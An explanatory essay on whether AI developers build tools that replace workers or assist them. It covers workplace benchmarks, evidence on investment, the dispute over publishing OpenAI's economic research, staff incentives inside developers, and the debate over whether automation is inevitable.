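GDPx is also the name of a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built on this prediction. It covers 11 fields chosen for expected demand, including finance, law, chip design and software engineering, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should be judged on the fields where AI will have most impact, and criticises other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy.

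Other workplace benchmarks start from existing jobs. One is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for which OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy and take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a professional's work with an AI model's without being told which was which. In 47.6 percent of comparisons, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's.

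Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of GDPval, which scores models with Elo ratings. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra led on several other workplace tests, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at every kind of office work.

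The company Mercor produces the AI Productivity Index, which tested models on 400 cases from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.0 percent. A later version, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on long tasks that require several applications and a realistic set of files. In January 2026, the top score was 24.0 percent, by Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released several generations of models, so neither score reflects what AI can do at the end of 2026.

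The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring replacement directly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if clients choose the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, for each one.

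The best automation rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks compared by experts, from 44 occupations | 47.6% rated at least as good as a professional's (2025) |
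| AI Productivity Index | 400 cases in four professions | 67.0% (2025) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 24.0% completed at the first attempt (January 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 41.3% acceptable to a client (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | 12% (early November 2026) |

These percentages measure different things, so a higher score on one benchmark doesn't mean AI is closer to replacing the people who do that work.

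A benchmark can influence research by showing engineers what to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to human experts mainly because of poor formatting. When they prompted it to check its work, including the layout, the share of agents that inspected their own files rose from 15 to 97 percent, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and experts preferred the model's work more often, by 5 percentage points. A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026). The benchmark may have helped set that goal, though customers could have asked for the same thing without it.

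Developers can also use scores in marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the release as "A new standard for professional work". Riley reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. A manager who wants to cut costs can easily compare the price of a finished task with an employee's pay. The score doesn't measure how much better the employee would work with the model.

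Workplace benchmarks tend to leave out cooperation because it is hard to score. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people and gives the model all the context in the first prompt. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. A model therefore gets no credit for asking a useful question, explaining its reasoning to a colleague or helping someone learn.

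### A benchmark for people working with AI

In August, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position* that researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI system beats people at it on its own, and that this steers the field toward replacing people. They want developers to report how well people perform with a new model as well as how well the model performs alone.

Their suggested first test uses real programming problems from open-source projects. Researchers would compare four arrangements:

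- a person alone
- an AI system alone
- a person and an AI system working together in real time
- a person and an AI system taking turns

They would record how many problems each arrangement solves, how long this takes and whether participants are right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything.

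Some evidence suggests that such a test would reward different models. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI system isn't always the one people work best with, because people may struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Chen and Chan's study of creative work, in which non-experts who used a language model for feedback produced work closer in quality to that of experts, while experts who let it write for them did worse.

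These tests would be slow and expensive. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, which could affect the result as much as the model does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI simulations of people for early screening and real participants for systems close to release. They admit that the simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, biases and the variety of real users.

Even a good test of teamwork would not measure whether a tool is worker-friendly. The Automator, for example, could greatly raise a novice's performance while making a mechanic's expertise worthless. Employers considering layoffs could also use the test to find out when the AI system does as well alone as with a person. To help workers, a benchmark would have to reward tools that require and develop expertise, as the proposed learning test begins to do.

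### Whether assistive tools can compete

Assistive tools can be profitable. In the invented example, the firm's profit rises from 40 to 45 with the assistive tool, so it would buy the tool if no machine existed. Developers also have a reason to sell AI that keeps experts in charge, because Patwardhan and colleagues estimated in GDPval that professionals could save time and money by trying a model first, checking the result and doing the task themselves if it wasn't good enough. Basis, an accounting start-up that tested GPT-6.2 Astra early, told OpenAI that its average time for long accounting jobs had halved. Whether such savings help accountants depends, as with Sun's two software companies, on how much more work their firms can find.

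The squeeze argument applies whether automation earns more because of a market failure or because it is more useful. But if investors are underrating assistive tools, a developer could eventually profit by building them, and competition would then help workers.

A second reason to expect demand for assistive tools is that AI still makes too many mistakes to work alone. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59 percent of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

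Mistakes can also be hard to spot. For one project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed only 6.25 percent.

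But even an unreliable agent can save a client money. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and running an agent and checking its work costs $60 (an invented figure). The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, the client spends about $228 on average, which is more than the freelancer's fee. At 41.3 percent, the average falls to about $177. Trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time, when freelancers are still doing most of the work.

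Acemoglu and colleagues' view that automation must be nearly flawless is therefore strongest where mistakes are dangerous or hard to detect, as in aircraft maintenance. A client can see and reject a bad logo or short animation. Developers are also automating some of the checking. In tests by the Center for AI Safety, results improved when a second agent criticised each project as a demanding client would.

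### How much is known about the split in investment

There is little direct evidence on how investment is divided between AI that replaces work and AI that assists it. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotal evidence that much of the industry's effort goes into automating tasks and building general capabilities.

In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on their earlier analyses of 24,758 AI patents from the previous decade. They conclude that automation dominates, because the vast majority of the patents concern tasks in which AI is suited to replacing people. Patents that improve existing technology mostly relate to predictable work that people do individually. More disruptive patents tend to involve unpredictable mental work, but still more often individual tasks than collaborative ones. In health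 care, they found more patents for automating tasks such as the analysis of scans than for tools that help doctors plan treatment.

They offer four explanations. Two of them, that helping people well is difficult and that companies want quick savings on labour, overlap with the economists' account. They also argue that the men who file most patents and receive most AI funding have favoured values such as efficiency and control. The fourth explanation is that research on how people use computers has had limited influence on industry. AI patents have cited only 13.4 percent of publications from that field's main conferences, compared with 25 percent in fields such as computer vision.

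This supports the claim that inventors lean toward automation, but it doesn't measure the split in investment. A patent for a minor feature counts as much as one for a product that cost billions to develop. The type of task is also an imperfect guide to a tool's effect on workers. The AMT Assistant would make a mechanic more valuable even though it would fill in their paperwork, which is predictable work that one person does alone. The patents also come from many kinds of organisation over ten years, so they may not reflect what frontier developers are doing now.

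A better measure would record how much computing power and staff time each developer puts into products that replace people and into products that assist them. Much of the spending would be hard to classify even with full access to a company's accounts, because it goes into general-purpose models that serve both uses. The clearest differences would appear in work done after those models are built, such as collecting data from skilled workers, training a model to give advice and testing it with the people who will use it.

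## What employees can change inside a developer

The third premise of the squeeze argument is that staff don't control a developer's resources, so their own projects survive only if they do little to set the developer back in the race. This premise is hard to test directly because developers don't publish lists of the projects their managers turned down. The best-documented dispute is over whether a developer's own economists could publish what they learned about jobs, which costs much less than a training run.

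### Five means of influence

| Means | What an employee could do for workers | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | Work on a tool that advises mechanics | Managers who allocate chips and staff |
| Setting evaluations | Score how well people do with a model, not only how well it does alone | Executives who decide which scores matter for a release |
| Publishing findings | Show that a product weakens skills or reduces hiring | Reviewers in policy, legal and communications teams |
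| Persuading managers | Argue for a default that asks for a person's judgement | Anyone senior to the manager who agreed |
| Giving away equity wealth | Fund research or campaigns on jobs | Nobody at the company, once the employee has sold the shares |

Someone who writes a test can influence many colleagues at once. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads frontier evaluations at OpenAI, helped create GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) quotes Patwardhan as saying that no model matched human experts when OpenAI released the test, but that months later the company had a win rate above 80 percent. The test may not have caused the improvement, but it gave researchers a target. An employee could instead propose a test that scores people and AI together, as Kulveit and colleagues want, but executives would have to care about the result.

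Equity gives staff the most freedom, but they can use it only outside the company. According to Sun, Anthropic employees have committed billions of dollars of their own wealth to nonprofits of their choice, many of which try to prevent AI catastrophes. In February 2026, several dozen AI employees and campaigners attended a San Francisco fundraiser for an effort to make job losses from AI a Democratic campaign issue. The pollster David Shor told them that $700 billion a year was going into AI. Even billions in donations are small by comparison. The donations also grow with the share price, so an Anthropic employee can give more to help displaced workers if the company sells more agents.

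Sun also told 80,000 Hours that because so few people can build frontier AI, their personal beliefs can decide what gets built and who can buy it. For example, DeepMind was running out of money in its early days because investors wouldn't back scientists with no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund rescued it because he personally believed AGI was possible. Similarly, Vint Cerf and the other designers of the early internet built it on open protocols because they wanted it to be open.

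These examples fit the third premise better than they first appear to. Nosek had money to invest, and Cerf was designing a network before anyone had a large business to protect. An engineer who joins a frontier developer today has neither advantage. A few star researchers have bargaining power, since rivals have offered pay packages of around $100 million to hire them. Such a researcher could perhaps demand chips for a worker-friendly project as a condition of staying, but most employees could not.

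### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led AGI Readiness, a team that studied whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI, and had advised executives and the board on the subject. The company's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, had recently been part of that team. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that they would now work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, and that the rest of AGI Readiness would join other teams. Fortune (2024) saw the break-up as a further sign that safety was becoming a lower priority at the company.

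The move put the economists who study whether AI destroys jobs under Chatterji, a senior economist. It also brought them closer to the company's lobbying. By December 2025, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. Lehane, who presents OpenAI's case to governments, had done damage control for President Bill Clinton and later worked for Airbnb and Coinbase.

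Staff had complained about limits on publishing before the reorganisation, so it can't have created them, though it may have tightened them. Brundage wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that the constraints had "become too much". But Brundage considered some constraints reasonable in industry, had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules, and gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased.

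WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown more guarded about releasing negative findings on the economy, and that at least two economic researchers had left over it. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which gives the most careful account of the wording of his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other outlets reported this as the stronger accusation that the team had become a propaganda arm.

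Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo soon afterwards. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Kwon wrote that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects".

Sun's essay of April 2026 drew on more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy experts over two and a half months, according to Sun's newsletter, jasmi.news. Several sources told Sun that Lehane and his team seemed to give low priority to studies that might embarrass the company. The topics included AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between urban and rural users, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane instead stressed the jobs and growth that OpenAI's data centres would bring. One employee said Lehane would refuse to release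 a paper about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

Lehane gave Sun a different description, saying he wanted the economists in his department to inform public policy rather than do "niche" academic work. He compared this to preferring applied physics over theoretical physics.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Publishing constraints had become too much | Brundage, in public |
| Economic research was in tension with advocacy | Cunningham, in an internal message that WIRED's sources described |
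| OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings | Unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED |
| At least one other economic researcher left over it | Unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED |
| OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish | Kwon, in an internal memo |
| Particular studies received low priority | Several unnamed sources who spoke to Sun |
| Papers on problems had to wait for solutions | One unnamed employee who worked with Lehane |
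| The team should do applied work that informs policy | Lehane, on the record |

The most serious claims therefore rest on people whose names and motives readers can't check. Two journalists heard similar stories months apart, which makes them more credible, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. Kwon's memo makes the quotation that anonymous sources attribute to Lehane more plausible, because both tie research on problems to solutions. But a company can follow Kwon's advice and still publish everything, whereas under the rule attributed to Lehane, a finding about lost jobs would stay unpublished until OpenAI knew what to do about the losses.

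Lehane's explanation covers some of the sidelined topics better than others. Long-run forecasting is arguably theoretical, but figures on who is not using ChatGPT would have a practical use for a government deciding where to spend money on training. OpenAI did publish some research on this in 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Cunningham wrote with Chatterji and five others, found that the early gap between male and female users had closed. That was good news for the company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published bad news.

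These accounts describe OpenAI controlling which questions its economists pursue and which answers the public sees. Such control is hard for outsiders to detect because an unfinished study leaves no published record. None of the accounts includes a claim that OpenAI falsified a result.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has released much research on jobs since WIRED's report, some of it uncomfortable. In April 2026 it published a framework that sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by what AI might do to them. OpenAI put 18 percent of the jobs, about 27 million, at relatively high risk of automation. Another 24 percent were likely to "reorganize", 12 percent could grow, and 46 percent would see less immediate change.

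A reader could reasonably find the same research worrying or reassuring, depending on how it is described. OpenAI's summary describes the 24 percent as jobs that reorganise, while Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes them as roles in which employment could shrink even though people still lead the work. Axios also reports the paper's cautions that the categories are not forecasts of job losses and that unemployment had so far risen less among workers in the high-risk group than among those facing the least change.

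Later publications tend to emphasize opportunities for workers. A September report from OpenAI, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), covers people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. OpenAI lists it on its website under Global Affairs, Lehane's department. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance work, and larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. These findings may well be correct, but they are also the ones a company would most like to publish.

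Releasing data does more to answer the critics, because outsiders can reach their own conclusions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced a public dataset on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Anyone can download it and publish findings from it without asking the company. But it records what consumers do with ChatGPT, and economists would have to combine it with other data to learn anything about pay or layoffs.

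In June, OpenAI set up the Economic Research Exchange for questions that need private data. OpenAI (2026) promised "credible, independent evidence" on how AI affects workers and firms. Chosen researchers receive $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and can use approved data under a confidentiality agreement. The suggested topics include displacement, unequal access and market concentration, so researchers are allowed to study job losses. OpenAI lists 14 individuals and teams in the first cohort, most of them at universities.

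The terms leave the company some control. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) says that researchers keep their independence in designing and analysing a study. But they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and take any publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path", which checks accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Privacy checks are easy to justify when the data come from users. A review for context could be harmless, or it could let the company delay a paper until it has prepared a response. How OpenAI uses the review will become clearer when a researcher finds something the company would prefer not to hear. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by the end of July, and even the shortest were to take between two and six months.

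### Unwelcome findings at Anthropic

Sun found Anthropic's researchers less afraid to publish unfavorable findings about their own product. In January 2026, the company released a paper showing that a small but growing fraction of users let Claude make their most personal and consequential decisions, and that many of them later regret it.

Another study that month, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), bears directly on expertise. It was a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half wrote code with Trio by hand, and half could ask an AI assistant in a side panel. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used.

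The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the engineers who worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI system's work. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write everything.

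The study used one short task with an immediate quiz, so it can't show what happens to engineers over a career. The assistant also only answered questions in a chat panel, whereas an agent might leave a beginner with even less to do. Still, the result suggests that a better tool would explain its work to beginners, or leave them some of the code to write, so that they build the expertise that makes them worth employing.

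Anthropic already offered similar optional learning modes before the study, so the study can't have led to them. A stronger response would be to turn such a mode on by default for people new to a subject. Sun mentions no change to Claude as a result of either January paper. Neither paper has an obvious route into the product, since the researchers can publish quiz scores but other teams decide how Claude Code behaves when a junior engineer uses it.

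Those teams have strong commercial reasons not to change it. Sun reports that demand for agents raised Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026. A tool that stops to teach would annoy customers who want the job done. Businesses can also drop such defaults from software they build on Anthropic's programming interface. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that this interface, rather than subscriptions, brings in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

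In March 2026 Anthropic put its teams for economics, societal impact and frontier safety into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, led by company co-founder Jack Clark. A founder can bring a researcher's findings to the chief executive, which may matter more than a formal right to publish. But Sun noticed that Clark seemed to be taking over from Amodei as the company's voice in the media. So at both companies, the economists work under someone who also speaks for the company in public.

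Few of Clark's hopes for workers concern Anthropic's products. He told Sun that society could choose to use money from AI to create many more jobs in teaching and nursing, and to pay them much better. When Sun asked whether the institute would lobby for the redistribution this requires, he called policy advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work". Anthropic published its economic proposals a few months later. According to Windfall Trust's summary, they include wage insurance, training grants, investment accounts for citizens and, if unemployment passes historical peaks, payments closer to a universal basic income. Governments would have to carry out nearly all of these measures, and none would require Anthropic to build a different kind of AI.

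### Why staff may not push

If employees never object, managers rarely need to overrule them. Sun spoke off the record with researchers at frontier developers for about an hour each and asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what to say. Most expected many jobs to disappear within a few years.

When Sun asked why they kept building the technology, many said benefits such as cures for diseases and cheap goods would be worth a painful transition. Others thought the path of technology was already fixed. Sun paraphrases their reasoning as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Someone who believes this has little reason to risk a career over a product's design. The squeeze argument may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because staff who accept it stop testing how much they could change.

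Money also gives employees a reason not to challenge their company. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people in the industry see few other chances to make money in the future, and that "many people are just cogs in the machine". Employees who count on equity to protect them if wages collapse have the most to lose by annoying the company when the danger to other workers looks greatest.

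Fear of professional retaliation can also keep staff from speaking openly. A researcher who had worked at two frontier developers would speak to Sun only anonymously for this reason. The researcher said some colleagues worry about jobs because they care about people, and others because unrest would be bad for business. Sun adds that industry sources were much gloomier in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". They may fear their employers, or they may exaggerate in private. Sun acknowledges that talk of a "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke.

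Long hours leave little energy for side projects. Sun describes Anthropic employees who work 80 hours a week and leave several agents running overnight. Employees may also lose bargaining power. Amodei has written that Anthropic might keep paying its employees long after they stop being economically useful in the usual sense, which implies the company expects to need them less.

Who joins and who stays may matter more than any of this, since it determines who is there to object. A doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley told Sun that about half of their cohort was finishing early to join AI companies, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to suit those employers. Sun thinks anyone who does policy advocacy from inside a developer will look like a shill, which gives people who want to criticise the industry a reason to stay away. Brundage called OpenAI one of the most impactful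 places to work, but concluded that some policy research is better done elsewhere. If sceptics stay out or leave, the remaining staff will agree with the company more often, even if nobody is silenced.

The kind of people who choose to work at a developer can also affect its research. OpenAI found that 98 percent of its employees had used its coding agent, Codex, in the previous month, compared with 17 percent of users in other organisations and 1 percent of individual users. Its researchers treat this as a preview of how other workplaces will change. Windfall Trust objects that people probably work at OpenAI because they are enthusiastic about AI, and that they get unlimited use of it and tips from the developers. An economist surrounded by such colleagues could easily overestimate how willing other workers will be to hand over their tasks to AI.

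This evidence comes largely from one journalist, who often interviewed friends and acquaintances in San Francisco. It shows that these pressures exist, but not how common they are or how often they have stopped a worker-friendly project.

### What earlier ethics staff ran into

Before 2025, researchers studied employees with similar aims at other technology companies. Their findings about particular companies are now out of date, but they show what such employees faced when the race to AGI was weaker or absent.

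Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Most said their employers acted on ethical problems mainly after pressure from outside, such as from customers, regulators or the press. Few had measures of success that rewarded the work, and much of it depended on individuals' own initiative.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to about two dozen people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. They identified three obstacles. Companies put product launches first, ethical benefits were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Staff who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

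Ordinary engineers had similar trouble. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Although software engineers have more power than most employees, insecure jobs, immigration status and their employers' incentives often kept them from acting.

The accounts from OpenAI describe very similar conditions. Its economists changed managers in a reorganisation. According to Fortune's sources, staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. Worker-friendliness is probably even harder to measure than fairness or privacy.

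### Competition or ordinary corporate interest

These older studies suggest that a company may ignore its ethics staff even without a race to AGI. Tobacco and oil companies had reasons to play down research that could damage them, and so would an AI developer with no rivals. It would still want friendly regulators, permission to build data centres and a public that doesn't blame it for unemployment. These motives are enough to explain Lehane's reported preference for good news about jobs and growth.

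A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Both compete for the same customers and researchers, yet Anthropic has published findings of a kind that OpenAI reportedly held back. Competition alone can't explain that difference. Anthropic's leaders may value candour more, but they also have a commercial reason to be candid, since the company has built its reputation on warning about AI. A study showing that AI can harm users fits that reputation but would undercut Lehane's message.

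Rivalry may even help researchers who want to publish. Sun told 80,000 Hours that executives sometimes profess concern about safety because the best researchers won't join otherwise. Safety work also helps to sell the product, because customers don't want models that misbehave. An employee who wants to preserve mechanics' wages usually can't make either argument to a manager. Few recruits seem to choose an employer by how its products affect other people's jobs, and an airline may prefer the tool that lets it pay mechanics less.

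Competition matters more when a finding calls for a costly change. Anthropic could get the quiz scores from a small experiment and publish them. If it then made Claude Code slower for beginners, customers could switch to Codex the same day. The company's economic proposals have the same limit. Windfall Trust reports that Anthropic would support slowing AI development if workers were displaced faster than the economy could adjust, but only if the slowdown applied to all firms equally.

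The third premise, that projects survive when they take little away from the company's effort to compete, therefore needs a correction. The studies that OpenAI reportedly sidelined would have used hardly any computing power. A project must also avoid embarrassing the company, and this would be true even if competition eased. To change a training run or a flagship product, however, an employee has to persuade the company to give up something its rivals will keep.

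## Whether refusing or leaving changes what gets built

An engineer who can't persuade a developer to build the Assistant can still refuse to work on the Automator, or resign. The fourth premise of the squeeze argument is that this changes little because someone else will do the work. Several researchers Sun interviewed gave this reason for staying in their jobs. The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, has published a much fuller defence of the idea.

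In Mechanize's essay *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that assist people is a false one. They expect someone to build the agents regardless of what others decide, so they think people can choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may slow but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

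Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He likens the essay's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. If technology is preordained in the same way, nobody is to blame for building it.

### Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue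 that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

Drago agrees that a new technology leads many people to see what they could build with it, but he thinks they can still choose what to work on first. For example, nobody has to invent a new cyberattack before inventing a better defence. People can also neglect or lose useful inventions. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

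Mechanize has the stronger case when only one engineer refuses or leaves. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone almost ready. Frontier AI looks more like the telephone than the Greek computer, because several companies are pursuing similar systems with similar methods. But a list of simultaneous inventions can't show that people had no alternatives, because it leaves out everything that nobody tried to build.

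Barnett and colleagues also argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, citing societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies, much like the Spanish. Similarly, vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses independently evolved eyes that work like cameras.

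Drago responds with examples of technologies and institutions that some societies never developed. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas also never developed a state with a complex bureaucracy.

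These examples refute the essay's claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. But they offer less hope to someone inside a frontier developer. A Mesoamerican city could manage without carts partly because its neighbours had none either, and Drago himself says that the societies without states lacked the kind of competition that produces states. If people are freest to choose where they have no competitors, his examples count against Mechanize but are compatible with the squeeze argument.

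### Whether anyone can hold back a useful technology

Barnett and colleagues then consider technologies that societies seem to have rejected. They think it was easy for the United States to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The essay gives other examples of failed restraint:

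- Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing, but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.
- The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

Human cloning is the hardest case for the essay. Barnett and colleagues reply that one generation of restraint proves little, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large advantage.

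Drago objects that Mechanize has narrowed its claim from technologies in general to only those that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim is impossible to disprove, because whenever people choose not to build a technology, Mechanize can say the advantage wasn't large enough.

Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and the industry's paid experts insisted that renewables could never compete. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, engineers improved it, and it can now compete on cost. Drago wants an equivalent for AI, a technology with similar benefits that leaves people with a place in the economy. He also cites the Apollo programme and the AI industry itself. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no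 return, and most of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed.

Mechanize is right that one country or company can rarely suppress something its rivals badly want, and Drago is right that people can change which technology is cheapest by investing in an alternative. But renewable energy needed decades of public money, so it is a better argument for subsidies than for resigning. The comparison is also imperfect because a factory can run on solar power exactly as it runs on coal power, while an airline that buys the AMT Assistant must still employ mechanics. The Assistant would have to make them good enough to justify their pay.

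### Whether full automation is more competitive

Mechanize's case ends with a version of the argument that agents will displace tools. The essay describes two ways to make cleaning more productive. One is to give a person a vacuum cleaner or robotic arm, though the person still has to be in the room. The other is to use humanoid robots that work alone, so that a company could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist people in the short run, because it can't yet do everything, but they expect full substitutes to be far more competitive in the long run.

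Drago's first reply is that money can't buy fast progress in AI without the right people, and very few people can advance the frontier. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly had to add another $500 million. If such people chose to work on assistive AI, it could improve faster than automation.

Drago's other reply is that harmful products create what he calls countermarkets, just as fast food helps sell weight-loss drugs. People whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them employable. They far outnumber the companies looking to automate, so the makers of these tools could get feedback sooner and improve their products faster. Greater sales might also bring costs down, as they did for solar panels. Drago admits that this market would shrink if too many people lost their incomes, so he wants developers to start now.

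Mechanize has the stronger argument about demand. The airline decides whether to employ mechanics at all, however badly a mechanic wants a tool that keeps the job worth having. Drago also relied on agents being poor in 2025, citing a description of them as "slop". A year later, clients would accept the best agent's work on about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Assistive tools can still win where an expert with AI does clearly better than AI alone, but developers are narrowing that gap in some occupations.

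Drago's argument about scarce talent is stronger. Mechanize's cleaning example assumes that the robot already exists and costs little to copy. Someone must build it first, and the people who are able to can choose what to work on. The example also leaves open how soon the robot will arrive.

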